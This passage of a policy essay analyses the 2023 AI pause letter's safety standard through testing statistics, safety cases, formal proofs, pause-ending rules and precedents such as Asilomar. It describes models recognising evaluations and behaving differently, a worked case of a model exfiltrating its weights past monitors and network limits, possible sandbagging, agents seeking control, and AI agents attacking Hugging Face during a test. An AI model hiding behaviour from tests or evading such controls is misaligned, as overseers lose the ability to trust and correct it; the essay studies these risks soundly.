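But a failure rate of one in a million may be far too high. If people hold 100 million conversations a day with a model, it would still fail 100 times a day. That is tolerable if a failure means a bad recipe, but not if it means working instructions for a nerve agent. The rule is impractical for the worst outcomes, because showing with 95% confidence that a system has less than a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe would take 300 years of operation without one.

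The trials also have to be independent and match real use. Three million slightly reworded versions of one question are closer to one trial than to three million. A model that can detect testing may also behave differently in real use.

Models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. Later in 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had expressed suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated audit. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals that seemed to represent this suspicion,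 the model behaved worse in some tests.

Raman and colleagues reasonably treat evaluation deception as a risk that cuts across the others. If a model misbehaves only when it is sure nobody is testing it, three million clean trials provide no information about how often it misbehaves in use.

Engineers have two good ways to deal with rare failures, although neither fully handles a model that recognises tests. The first is to concentrate testing on the dangerous cases. Suppose only one conversation in 10,000 gives the model any opportunity to do serious harm. A failure rate below one in 100 within those conversations would then keep the overall rate below one in a million, and 300 trials without a failure are enough to show a rate that low. But the developer has to know in advance which conversations are dangerous.

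Developers can also put several safeguards in a row. Aircraft makers test components separately and calculate how likely all the backups are to fail together, rather than flying three billion test hours. If three safeguards each miss one attack in 100, and do so independently, all three will miss only one in a million. But if one in every 100 of each safeguard's misses has a cause that defeats all three, such as a trick that fools every monitor because the company trained them all on the same data, the combined rate is about one in 10,000, a hundred times worse. Showing that an AI system is safe therefore consists largely of ruling out such shared causes, and repeating the same tests doesn't help with that.

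### Building a system in order to study it

The letter's standard applies before a system is "developed", but a developer can't run any trials on a model that doesn't exist yet. Of the objections to the standard, this one is the most damaging to the letter's wording.

Developers can use smaller models to forecast fairly well how a model's average error will fall with more computation, but not which new abilities will appear or what the model will do with them. Safety research also goes out of date. A colleague told Aaronson in 2023 that he had signed the letter because the papers he and other academics had started writing about ChatGPT's safety became obsolete when OpenAI released GPT-4 a few months later.

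A regulator could grant permission in stages, asking at each stage for enough evidence to justify the next step rather than for confidence in a finished system that nobody has seen. Suppose a company plans a model that will use 16 times as much computation as its last one. It could pause training at 2, 4 and 8 times the last model's computation and test the partly trained model each time, under tight security. The evidence from each round of tests would only have to justify doubling the computation. The company would then need further evidence to use the model internally, and still more to release it.

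Pausing training at intervals to test the model seems the most sensible way to fix the letter's standard, though it means giving up the strictest reading of "developed". It would fail if a dangerous ability appeared suddenly between two pauses, or if the partly trained model could already escape from the people testing it.

Some researchers think that no sequence of tests would work for AI agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people. *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 paper in Science by Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues including Bengio and Russell, considers such agents. If developers train one to maximise a reward that people can withhold, it has a strong incentive to stop them from controlling it if it gets the chance, because that would secure the reward for good.

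A safety test that gives an agent a real opportunity to take control is too dangerous to run. If the test offers no such opportunity, a clever enough agent may notice and behave well until it gets one, so passing would not prove the agent safe. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should control the resources needed to build them.

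Their argument rests on assumptions about what a very capable agent would want, and critics can point out that training may not produce an agent that single-mindedly pursues its reward. But in the July break-in at Hugging Face, agents attacked a third party while trying to do well on a test. The proposed ban is also much narrower than the letter's standard, since it would not cover chatbots, medical models or short-term assistants. The ban need not be permanent, because the argument is only that testing can't show these agents are safe, and some other method might.

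### A safety case for one model

Bengio and colleagues want AI developers to write safety cases, as aircraft makers do. A safety case is more than test results but less than proof. It consists of a claim about the system, an argument that breaks the claim into smaller ones, and evidence for each smaller claim.

*Safety Cases*, by Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), adapts the method to advanced AI and identifies four kinds of argument a developer could make. The first is that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. The second is that, if it could cause one, control measures such as monitoring would stop it. The third is that, if those measures might fail, the model is trustworthy enough not to try. The fourth, for models too powerful for people to judge directly, relies on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned people's trust.

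Suppose a company wants its new model to write code on the company's own computers for six months. One danger is that the model copies its weights to a machine that the company doesn't control. The claim is that this won't happen. The company can't show that the model would never try, so it makes a control argument:

- The weights take up 2,000 gigabytes, and the network lets out at most 5 gigabytes a day without human approval. Smuggling out a full copy would take 400 days. The evidence is a measurement of the network.
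- A monitoring system would notice an attempt long before that. As evidence, engineers have told a copy of the model to try to smuggle data past the monitor 300 times, and the monitor caught it every time. By the rule of three, the company can be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of attempts like these.
- The model can't switch off the monitor or the network limit. The evidence is a month of failed attempts by outside hackers.
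- Staff would respond to an alarm in time. The evidence comes from drills.

A reviewer can now challenge particular steps, such as whether the model could compress the weights and whether it was holding back in the 300 attempts. The last question is the hardest, because the company can't measure the danger without the model's honest effort. But it is far more specific than "Is AI safe?", and researchers can work on it.

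A safety case also makes it easier to see how much confidence is justified. If each of the four steps has a 95% chance of being right, and they are independent, the whole argument has an 81% chance of holding. To reach 99% overall, each step would need about a 99.75% chance of being right. Independent barriers instead raise the overall chance of success. If either the network limit or the monitor would be enough alone, and each has a 95% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is also 99.75%.

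The objection about the word "confident" also applies to producing those percentages. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tried to attach numbers to an argument that a model could not do serious harm through cyberattacks. They found this difficult, but the attempt improved the argument by drawing attention to its weak points.

The standard can be meaningful without an agreed number. Juries reach verdicts without an agreed percentage for "beyond a reasonable doubt" because the law specifies who decides and which arguments they hear first. Clymer and colleagues suggest a similar process for AI, in which regulators would review the developer's safety case alongside a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous.

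Someone does need to argue against a developer's safety case. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, was riddled with errors. He concluded that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. A company that has already announced a release date for its model could easily make the same mistake.

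### How far company reports get

For years, AI companies mostly argued that their models were unable to do serious harm. This was the easiest argument to make, and it was convincing for weak models.

The argument that models were safe because they were unable to cause serious harm started to fail in 2025. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, it said it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for every earlier model, that the model would give meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon. It had not established that the model was dangerous either. It released the model with stronger safeguards, and so began to argue that it could control the risk. OpenAI made a similar decision about its ChatGPT agent in July.

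Anthropic came closer to a full safety case in October 2025, when it published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. The company argued that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals, that it lacked the skill to carry out complicated sabotage undetected, and that monitoring would catch many attempts. It concluded that the risk of the model contributing significantly to a later catastrophe was very low but not completely negligible. The evaluator METR reviewed the report and agreed with the overall conclusion, though not with every argument for it. In February 2026, Anthropic described the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 in nearly the same words.

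These reports are an advance because outsiders can see the reasoning and criticise it. But a "very low" risk could mean one in 1,000 or one in a million. Some of the evidence is also weak. When Anthropic judged in November 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 could not fully replace a junior researcher, it relied partly on a small survey of its own staff. It is sensible to ask people who use the model every day, but they work for the company that wants to release it.

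More importantly, the reports concern existing models with limited abilities and contain no argument that would cover a much stronger successor. In September 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his statement as a sign of growing agreement within the industry. The statement is close to an admission that the companies can't yet meet the letter's standard for the systems they plan to build next.

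### Mathematical guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, proposes avoiding the limits of testing by having developers supply a mathematical guarantee of safety. The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is correct, a verifier then proves either that the system satisfies the specification or that its probability of failure is below some bound.

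Such a proof is realistic for an AI system that controls the heating in a greenhouse. The world model is some physics about heat, the specification is that the temperature stays between 10 and 35 degrees, and the verifier shows that no sequence of sensor readings can make the controller let the temperature leave that range. The proof covers cases nobody thought to test, and it holds even if the controller can recognise a test.

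Each component is much harder to build for a general-purpose assistant. Specifying that the assistant must never help anyone make a weapon would require a mathematical definition of helping. The world model would have to include the people who read the answers and what they might do next. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols, but the threats people worry about are physical and far too complicated to model in the necessary detail. For example, proving that a DNA synthesis machine never makes a dangerous virus would require knowing which sequences are dangerous to humans.

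The objection that safety proofs would take far too long to write is much weaker than it was two years ago. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. It supplied certificates for some of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Aaronson reported that almost nobody had yet understood any of the proofs. This need not matter for safety, because a reliable checker can confirm a proof that no person can follow, even if the AI system that wrote it is untrustworthy.

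People still have to understand what has been proved. An OpenAI model had shown a few weeks earlier that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time from a smooth start. Aaronson noted that the result applied when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and that the case without such a force was still open. Mathematicians noticed the distinction at once because they had argued over the exact wording of the problem for decades. Nobody has a comparable wording for "the assistant does no serious harm", so a flawless proof of a slightly wrong statement could give false confidence.

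AI has therefore made one of the three components much easier and left the other two almost as hard as before. The approach looks most useful for the controls that confine an AI system. A company could prove that a network limit has no bug that would let a model exceed it. This would strengthen the safety case described above without requiring the company to define good behaviour for the model.

### Nothing today, or nothing ever?

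The claim that no developer could meet the letter's standard might mean that nobody can do so now, or that nobody ever could. In the first case the standard implies a pause, with research to do in the meantime, and in the second it implies a permanent ban.

Developers can already meet the standard for weak systems. A good safety case for the greenhouse controller, or for a chatbot with the abilities of those from 2022, would satisfy most people. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for an internal Anthropic audience, evhub (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Good behaviour by a model that people can supervise is weak evidence of how a model they can't supervise will behave.

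It is much less clear whether anyone could show that the risks of superintelligence are manageable, and people who have worked on the question for years disagree. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records an August 2026 debate between Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who has worked at AI laboratories and at Britain's AI Security Institute. Yudkowsky expected that aligning superintelligence was "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving indicated strong disagreement.

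Even Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions, and it leaves open that better ones could do the work with far more time. Lifland expects the work to take many years and doubts that AI companies can shorten it to one or two by using AI to speed up the research. So developers may be able to meet the standard, but only after a very long pause.

Dario Amodei, in a passage that Lifland quotes, says he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". On his reasoning, if the standard were impossible to meet, developers should obey it by stopping rather than drop it. That seems right if safe AI is impossible, but less clearly right if AI could be safe and nobody could ever show it, because a permanent ban would then give up the benefits of a system that would have done no harm. Since nobody could tell which was the case, people would still have to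 compare the harm of building unsafe AI with the loss from banning safe AI.

### How a pause would end

Matthew Barnett (2023) took up the worry behind Aaronson's question in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. He thought an indefinite pause would probably do more harm than good, and found it somewhat plausible that a pause would become indefinite, especially if its supporters didn't specify when it should end. One of his main concerns was enforcement. As computers and training methods improve, dangerous systems become cheaper to build, so a ban that at first covers a few large data centres eventually has to cover many smaller ones. If the number of chips needed to train a given model halved every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 100 in ten years. Barnett feared that a lasting global ban would need something like a world government with intrusive surveillance.

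This is a serious objection to a pause of decades, but much less so to one of two or three years. It is also a reason to use the pause to set up rules for tracking chips, since that is easier while training still requires very many of them.

wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that a pause would probably bring an AI winter, a long period of scarce funding. Huge investment drives AI progress, on this view, and the momentum would be difficult to recover once lost. An abrupt halt to the whole industry may have that effect, but companies could continue to sell their existing models, and demand for those gives investors a reason to stay.

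Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a pause in which a leading company would stop its largest training runs, on terms it defined itself, and move its staff to alignment research and products. It would resume if other companies didn't follow. When such a pause would end is clear, but that depends on what competitors do, not on whether anyone has shown that AI is safe. Lifland likewise favours resuming, as slowly as possible, if negotiations with China fail and its government seems determined to race ahead. Both plans answer Aaronson's question with the second half of his own test, which is to end the pause when continuing it looks more dangerous than stopping it.

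A fixed date is simpler because everyone can tell when it has arrived. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, Lifland's organisation, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040. But if researchers solved the problem in 2033, seven years would be wasted, and if they had not solved it by 2040, the date would be a poor reason to go ahead.

The best-known attempt to make lifting a ban depend on evidence is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Its signatories include Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

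This improves on the 2023 letter in two ways. It applies only to superintelligence, so researchers could still build and study weaker systems, which partly answers the objection that they need something to study. It also replaces the vague "we" in "we are confident" with scientists and the public.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser at the White House, dismissed such statements as impossible to turn into policy. He has a point, because neither condition includes a way to measure it. If "broad scientific consensus" means nearly everyone, a few determined pessimists could keep the ban in place forever. If it means a majority, the ban could end while 40% of experts still expected disaster. The boundary of superintelligence is also unclear, since developers might cross it without intending to.

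Russell defended the statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose developers think it might cause human extinction. His defence works if scientists can agree beforehand on what would persuade them. Governments could, for example, appoint a panel that includes well-known optimists and pessimists, have it state publicly what evidence it would need, and require the support of three quarters of its members to lift the ban. The result would still depend on who sat on the panel, as it does with the bodies that approve drugs.

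Polls offer some guidance on public buy-in, although the answers depend on the questions. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the institute released with its statement, 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% wanted development to go as fast as possible. The 64% includes both people who want proof first and people who would not accept any proof. The wording also makes caution seem to have no downside, and almost anyone would like a new technology to be proven safe if they didn't have to give anything up for it.

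A 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, found that 80% of Americans wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred speed even if it meant fewer rules. So most people still support caution when told it could slow AI development, though "rules" is a much milder word than "prohibition".

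Support for an actual pause seems to be lower. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of Americans supported a pause on AI research and 25% opposed it. YouGov, using different wording, had found support of around 60%. All of these pollsters asked people whether to be careful or to stop. To measure public support for lifting a ban, they would have to describe a particular system, the evidence for its safety and the remaining risk, and ask people whether they accepted it.

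## Whether the standard is applied evenly

A standard that developers can meet may still be unfair if nobody else has to meet it. Critics complained that the Future of Life Institute demanded well-justified confidence from people who build powerful AI, but not from inventors of other technologies, companies already selling AI, or anyone who wants to delay it.

### Why AI and not the printing press?

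Aaronson's first question to the signatories was whether their reasoning would have stopped "basically any nascent technology", such as the printing press, radio, aircraft or the internet. Each time, people could have argued that nobody knew the consequences and that terrible people would probably misuse the invention. He challenged signatories who dismissed talk of an AI apocalypse to accept that, by the same reasoning, Europe should have paused improvements in printing to avert its religious wars and in radio to prevent the rise of Hitler, and that people should have trusted their governments to manage these pauses.

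Printing would have failed the letter's standard, since nobody in 1450 had good grounds for confidence that its effects would be positive. The standard's second sentence raises the bar further, because it requires more confidence as a system's "potential effects" grow, and few inventions have had larger effects than printing. Read literally, the standard is strictest for the most important inventions, including the most beneficial ones. It makes more sense if the required confidence rises with the irreversible harm an invention could do. Printed propaganda helped to inflame wars that killed millions, but Europe recovered, and people never lost control of the presses.

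The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued against precaution in AI four years before the letter. Its *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) recommends an "innovation principle" instead, on the grounds that the vast majority of innovations are beneficial and pose little risk. Under this principle, governments should clear the way for new technology and deal with specific problems if they occur. The ten harms the report attributes to precaution include slower development, higher prices, weaker economic growth and lost ground to China. Several of them amount to the same harm, since slow and expensive development leads to fewer products and higher prices.

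The innovation principle describes the average technology. If 999 of every 1,000 inventions turned out to be harmless, it would be silly to make every inventor prove safety, but also silly to ignore evidence about a particular invention. Similarly, postal workers don't open every parcel, because nearly all are harmless, but they do clear the building if they suspect that one contains a bomb.

In 2023 people disagreed about whether AI was inherently dangerous. Samuel (2023), in *Response to the March 2023 'Pause Giant AI Experiments'*, accepted that AI could lead to future dangers but called it neither safe nor dangerous in itself. Aaronson described Yudkowsky's opposing view that AI is "manifestly different" from every earlier technology because it "could become to us as we are to orangutans". A printing press can't make plans, copy itself or design a better press. Aaronson himself thought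 at the time that the story leading from GPT-5 to extinction had too many gaps. The difference in kind has been easier to see since AI agents broke into Hugging Face, but people still disagree about how dangerous it is.

### The institute's precedents

The Future of Life Institute also argued that society had stopped other technologies before. In a footnote to the letter, it named human cloning, human germline modification (changes to DNA that children inherit), gain-of-function research (experiments that can make microbes more contagious or deadly) and eugenics. Two days after the first press reports, it added the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms).

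Eugenics doesn't belong on the list, though the other four are real cases of restraint. Governments sterilised people by force, and when they stopped, they were not waiting for evidence that it was safe.

| Activity | What stopped | How long | What ended the halt | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Two kinds of experiment | About seven months from July 1974 | Rules for containment | Scientists, voluntarily |
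| Gain-of-function research | New US federal funding for some work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | October 2014 to December 2017 | A system for reviewing each risky proposal | US government |
| Human reproductive cloning | Attempts to create cloned babies | Since the late 1990s | Nothing so far | National governments |
| Germline editing | Pregnancies with edited embryos | Since 2015 by scientists' agreement, longer in many countries | Nothing so far | Scientists and governments |

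The institute wrote that scientists had "halted experiments using recombinant DNA technology", but *Trust in Science* describes a narrower request. In 1974, a group of scientists asked their colleagues to stop two kinds of experiment until an international conference could assess the risks. One kind put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into DNA that copies itself, and the other did the same with DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer.

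The Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA took place on 24–27 February 1975. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) stresses that individual scientists organised it, not governments. Nobody there could show that the experiments were safe. Instead, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the participants agreed that every experiment should include containment, matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. They sorted experiments into classes, each with its own level of protection.

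In December 1978, less than five years after biologists had stopped their own experiments, the US National Institutes of Health relaxed its guidelines. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that the new version suggested shifting the burden of proof to people who wanted special precautions.

Asilomar is a good precedent for a short pause to write rules, like the six-month one the institute proposed. It is a weaker precedent for the letter's standard, because the biologists could make the organisms they were worried about once they had suitable containment. That is closer to permission in stages. It also depends on containment working, and agents attacked Hugging Face even though OpenAI had supposedly isolated them.

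Germline editing is the closest match to the letter's standard. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus". These conditions are nearly the same as those in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, and a court sent him to prison for three years. A single scientist had broken the halt, but few tried to follow him. Even in this field, some countries let scientists edit embryos for research, so the rule restricts the use of edited embryos rather than their creation.

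These cases show that people can stop a technology, sometimes for decades, without proof that it does harm. They are much weaker evidence that people can stop one that is cheap or very profitable. There has never been much of a market for cloned babies, for example. Narayanan and Kapoor replied to the letter in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, objecting that language models cost far less to build than nuclear weapons or clones, and that many people already knew how to build them. A compressed model about as capable as GPT-3 could run on a 2020 laptop. That was a good argument against trying to contain models like GPT-3, but training a frontier model still takes a very large number of chips, which are easier to find than a laptop.

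### Drugs need approval and most software doesn't

The law already requires some inventors, but not others, to show that their products are safe. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous solvent without testing its safety, and more than 100 people died. Since 1938 American law has required drug makers to supply evidence of safety before they sell a new drug. A software company can normally release a program, even an unfinished one, without supplying such evidence.

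There is a sensible reason to require evidence of safety before release for medicines but not for most software. If a word processor crashes, the user loses an afternoon's work, and the company can send a repair to every copy overnight. A death caused by a medicine can't be undone. Regulators also ask for evidence first where software can kill directly, as in aircraft controls and pacemakers. So the fact that AI is software isn't enough to exempt it from the same requirement.

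AI, like chemistry, does not need a single default, but *The Proper Governance Default for AI* says the crucial issue is whether the "initial legal default" for AI should be precautionary or "proactionary" (favouring innovation).

If the letter's standard is fair, it should also apply to other technologies that could do irreversible harm on the same scale. In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in Science applied a similar standard to "mirror" bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life and might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They argued that nobody should create such bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Like the letter's standard, this puts the burden of proof on the builder before the thing exists. This rule was easier to accept, though, because nobody could yet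 make mirror bacteria and no industry depended on them.

### Why future models and not present ones?

The first work the institute cited in the letter was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. Its title describes these models as systems that string together likely words without understanding them. Within days, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) rejected the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They accused the institute of ignoring the people AI was already hurting while worrying about imaginary "powerful digital minds". The harms they listed were exploited workers and "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

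Margaret Mitchell, who had previously overseen ethical AI research at Google, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor made the comparison risk by risk. The institute had warned of machine-made propaganda, but they thought that spreading propaganda was much harder than writing it, and that the existing danger was people trusting careless mistakes. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice, and later found errors in 41. When the institute asked about automating all jobs, they pointed to workers who were earning less than $2 an hour to filter toxic material for ChatGPT. In response to the institute's fear of losing control of civilisation, they described personal assistants that criminals could hack to steal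 data or shut down systems. They added that a pause on new models does nothing about harm from models already in use.

The Future of Life Institute replied to this criticism in its FAQ. It acknowledged that AI systems "of any capacity" cause discrimination, misinformation and other harms, and denied that anyone had to choose between these problems and future ones. It had supported the EU's AI Act and action by American regulators against misleading claims about AI. The letter also called for liability, auditing and watermarks on synthetic media. Gebru and colleagues agreed with several of the letter's recommendations but thought the hype overshadowed them.

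The pause's exemption for GPT-4 and other existing systems is harder to defend given the letter's wording. The institute complained that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control" what the laboratories were building, and it called existing systems "powerful". If GPT-4 was powerful and its makers couldn't reliably control it, it had failed the standard. The institute still invited everyone to enjoy an "AI summer" with systems like it.

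Two things partly excuse the letter's exemption of GPT-4. New safety laws often exempt existing buildings, because changing a plan is cheaper than demolishing a house. The standard also demands less confidence where less is at stake, and GPT-4 could not have ended civilisation. But neither point justifies exempting GPT-4 from the first half of the standard, which requires positive effects. An even-handed regulator would have asked OpenAI to show that GPT-4's benefits outweighed its harms to artists, low-paid workers and people who believed its mistakes.

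Present and future risks can both be measured by expected harm. A system certain to injure 1,000 people and a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring a million both injure 1,000 people on average. By this measure, the fact that extinction would be worse doesn't justify ignoring wrongful arrests caused by face recognition, which Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists among existing dangers. A possible catastrophe also counts, even though it hasn't happened yet.

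Gebru and colleagues agree with the institute more than their tone suggests. They held AI companies responsible for making their products safe and wanted the law to require them to disclose their training data and model designs. This is largely an argument for extending the burden of proof to existing products. The case against worrying about future models has held up less well. Narayanan and Kapoor were right in 2023 that security was a real danger, but in July 2026 the attackers were AI agents far more capable than GPT-4.

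### Musk and the other signatories

Elon Musk was the letter's most famous signatory and the one with the most obvious conflict of interest. He had co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms in 2018. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that his foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. On 9 March 2023, two weeks before the date on the letter, he incorporated an AI company that became xAI.

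The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis pointed out in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that a ban on anything stronger than GPT-4 would mainly stop OpenAI and give its competitors, including companies whose staff had signed the letter, time to catch up. This is a fair criticism of how the institute designed the pause. xAI's first model, Grok, released in November 2023, was weaker than GPT-4, so Musk could have built it without breaking the pause he was calling for.

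The letter's standard doesn't favour companies that are behind, because it would have applied to any powerful system Musk built, just as it applied to OpenAI's. His conduct doesn't show that the standard is wrong, any more than a doctor's smoking shows that cigarettes are harmless. It does make his signature weaker evidence that he meant to follow the standard himself. It is also a good reason not to rely on voluntary restraint, since he has put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and gone on building.

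### Does delay have to meet the standard too?

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Cass Sunstein (2003) rejects strong versions of the principle because they lead "in no direction at all", rather than in a bad one. Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk to health or the environment. If people may not take a step until they have shown it to be safe, they may neither build a nuclear power station nor keep burning coal.

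If the letter's standard applied to delaying powerful AI as well as to developing it, the standard would rule out both. Delay would require well-justified confidence that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. Nobody has that confidence, because people whom AI could have cured might die during a delay.

Sunstein thinks people miss this because they see only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, so a danger from a new product seems worse than a benefit that never arrives. They also tend to think of nature as benign, though it kills far more people than most inventions do. Both habits make delaying AI look safer than it is.

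One defense of requiring only AI developers to show that the risks are manageable is that people who create a danger must justify it, while people who decline to create something need not. Drug law follows this rule, since nobody has to prove that it is safe not to invent a medicine. But the rule applies better to a company that chooses not to build AI than to a government that forbids it. A ban is an action, and the government should be able to defend its consequences.

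A better answer is to limit the rule to irrecoverable catastrophes, as Sunstein's own later proposals come close to doing. Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, a short version of his argument, criticises a strong principle that covers any risk, however small or reversible. Under the narrower rule, people compare the chance that building AI ends civilisation with the chance that waiting does. These chances are rarely equal, so the rule usually gives an answer. Recoverable losses still count, but in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

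### Bostrom's case for hurrying

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did as much as anyone to spread the fear of superintelligence, and the letter cites his book on the subject. But his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) argues that people alive today may have good reason to accept a large risk to get it soon. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because without it 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will be dead within about a century.

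His simplest model assumes that an average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence cured ageing, people would go through life with the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and would live about 1,400 years on average. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the assumption about ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

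Safety research can lower the risk while people wait, so they can choose to build powerful AI later rather than now or never. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has tables showing how long to wait, depending on the initial risk and how fast research reduces it.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk 5% at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
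| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If a 20% risk falls by a tenth each year, research lowers it by about 2 percentage points in the first year. But in the model, 2.5% of people die during that year, and each loses an 80% chance of a very long life, a combined loss of about 2 points as well. So waiting is hardly worthwhile.

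Wherever the model recommends waiting, Bostrom's formula implies that people should launch when the risk has fallen to

(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) / (m<sub>0</sub> + r)

Here m<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m<sub>1</sub> is the rate afterwards, and r is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the answer is a risk of about 19%, whatever the risk was at the start. With 8 billion people alive, that is equivalent to 1.5 billion deaths. Nobody would call such a risk manageable, so following the model would mean ignoring the letter's standard rather than just meeting it sooner.

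The basic model also seems to exaggerate the harm of waiting. It uses a death rate of 2.5% a year because that gives people an average of 40 more years of life. But 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or only 0.8% of the world's population, since most people alive today will die much later. Putting 0.8% into the same formula lengthens the wait in the 20% case from 8 months to about 11 years and lowers the risk at launch to about 6%. The true wait would be a little shorter, because the death rate will rise as today's population ages.

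It matters even more whose lives are counted. Bostrom deliberately considers only people who already exist. In 2003, he counted everyone who might ever live and calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The two papers don't contradict each other, but the choice of moral theory can change the justified delay from months to millions of years.

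Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to the 2026 paper partly for this reason. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand years of life, and he is appalled that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Häggström wants the support of a solid majority of the world's population, but he doesn't require unanimity because that would amount to a ban. Bostrom replied, in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, that he does not endorse the paper's view all things considered, and was working out what one part of a more complicated ethics would imply. He accepted that progress in ordinary longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer.

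Bostrom argues that delaying AI is unfair to some people. A healthy 25-year-old can easily wait ten years for safer AI, but a cancer patient can't. People who are old, sick or poor generally have less to lose from a risky early launch and more to gain. If a government gives extra weight to the worst off, as many people think it should, Bostrom's calculation favours an earlier launch. To treat people evenly, anyone who applies the letter's standard also has to count what these groups lose by waiting.

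The harms of a pause may still be smaller than the harms it prevents. Suppose, generously, that AI would end all deaths on the day it arrived and that a six-month pause would delay that day by six months. About 31 million people, or 0.4% of everyone alive, would then die because of the pause. Even if future generations count for nothing, the pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. A ten-year pause would have to lower it by nearly 8 points.

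Biologists had the same argument before the Asilomar conference. At an earlier meeting there, Francis Black of Yale complained that safety precautions would slow the fight against cancer. "It behooves us to accept some risk," he said in a speech quoted in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, and he was prepared to accept five or ten deaths. The halt biologists agreed to in 1974 lasted only months, and by 1982 patients were using human insulin made by bacteria with recombinant DNA.

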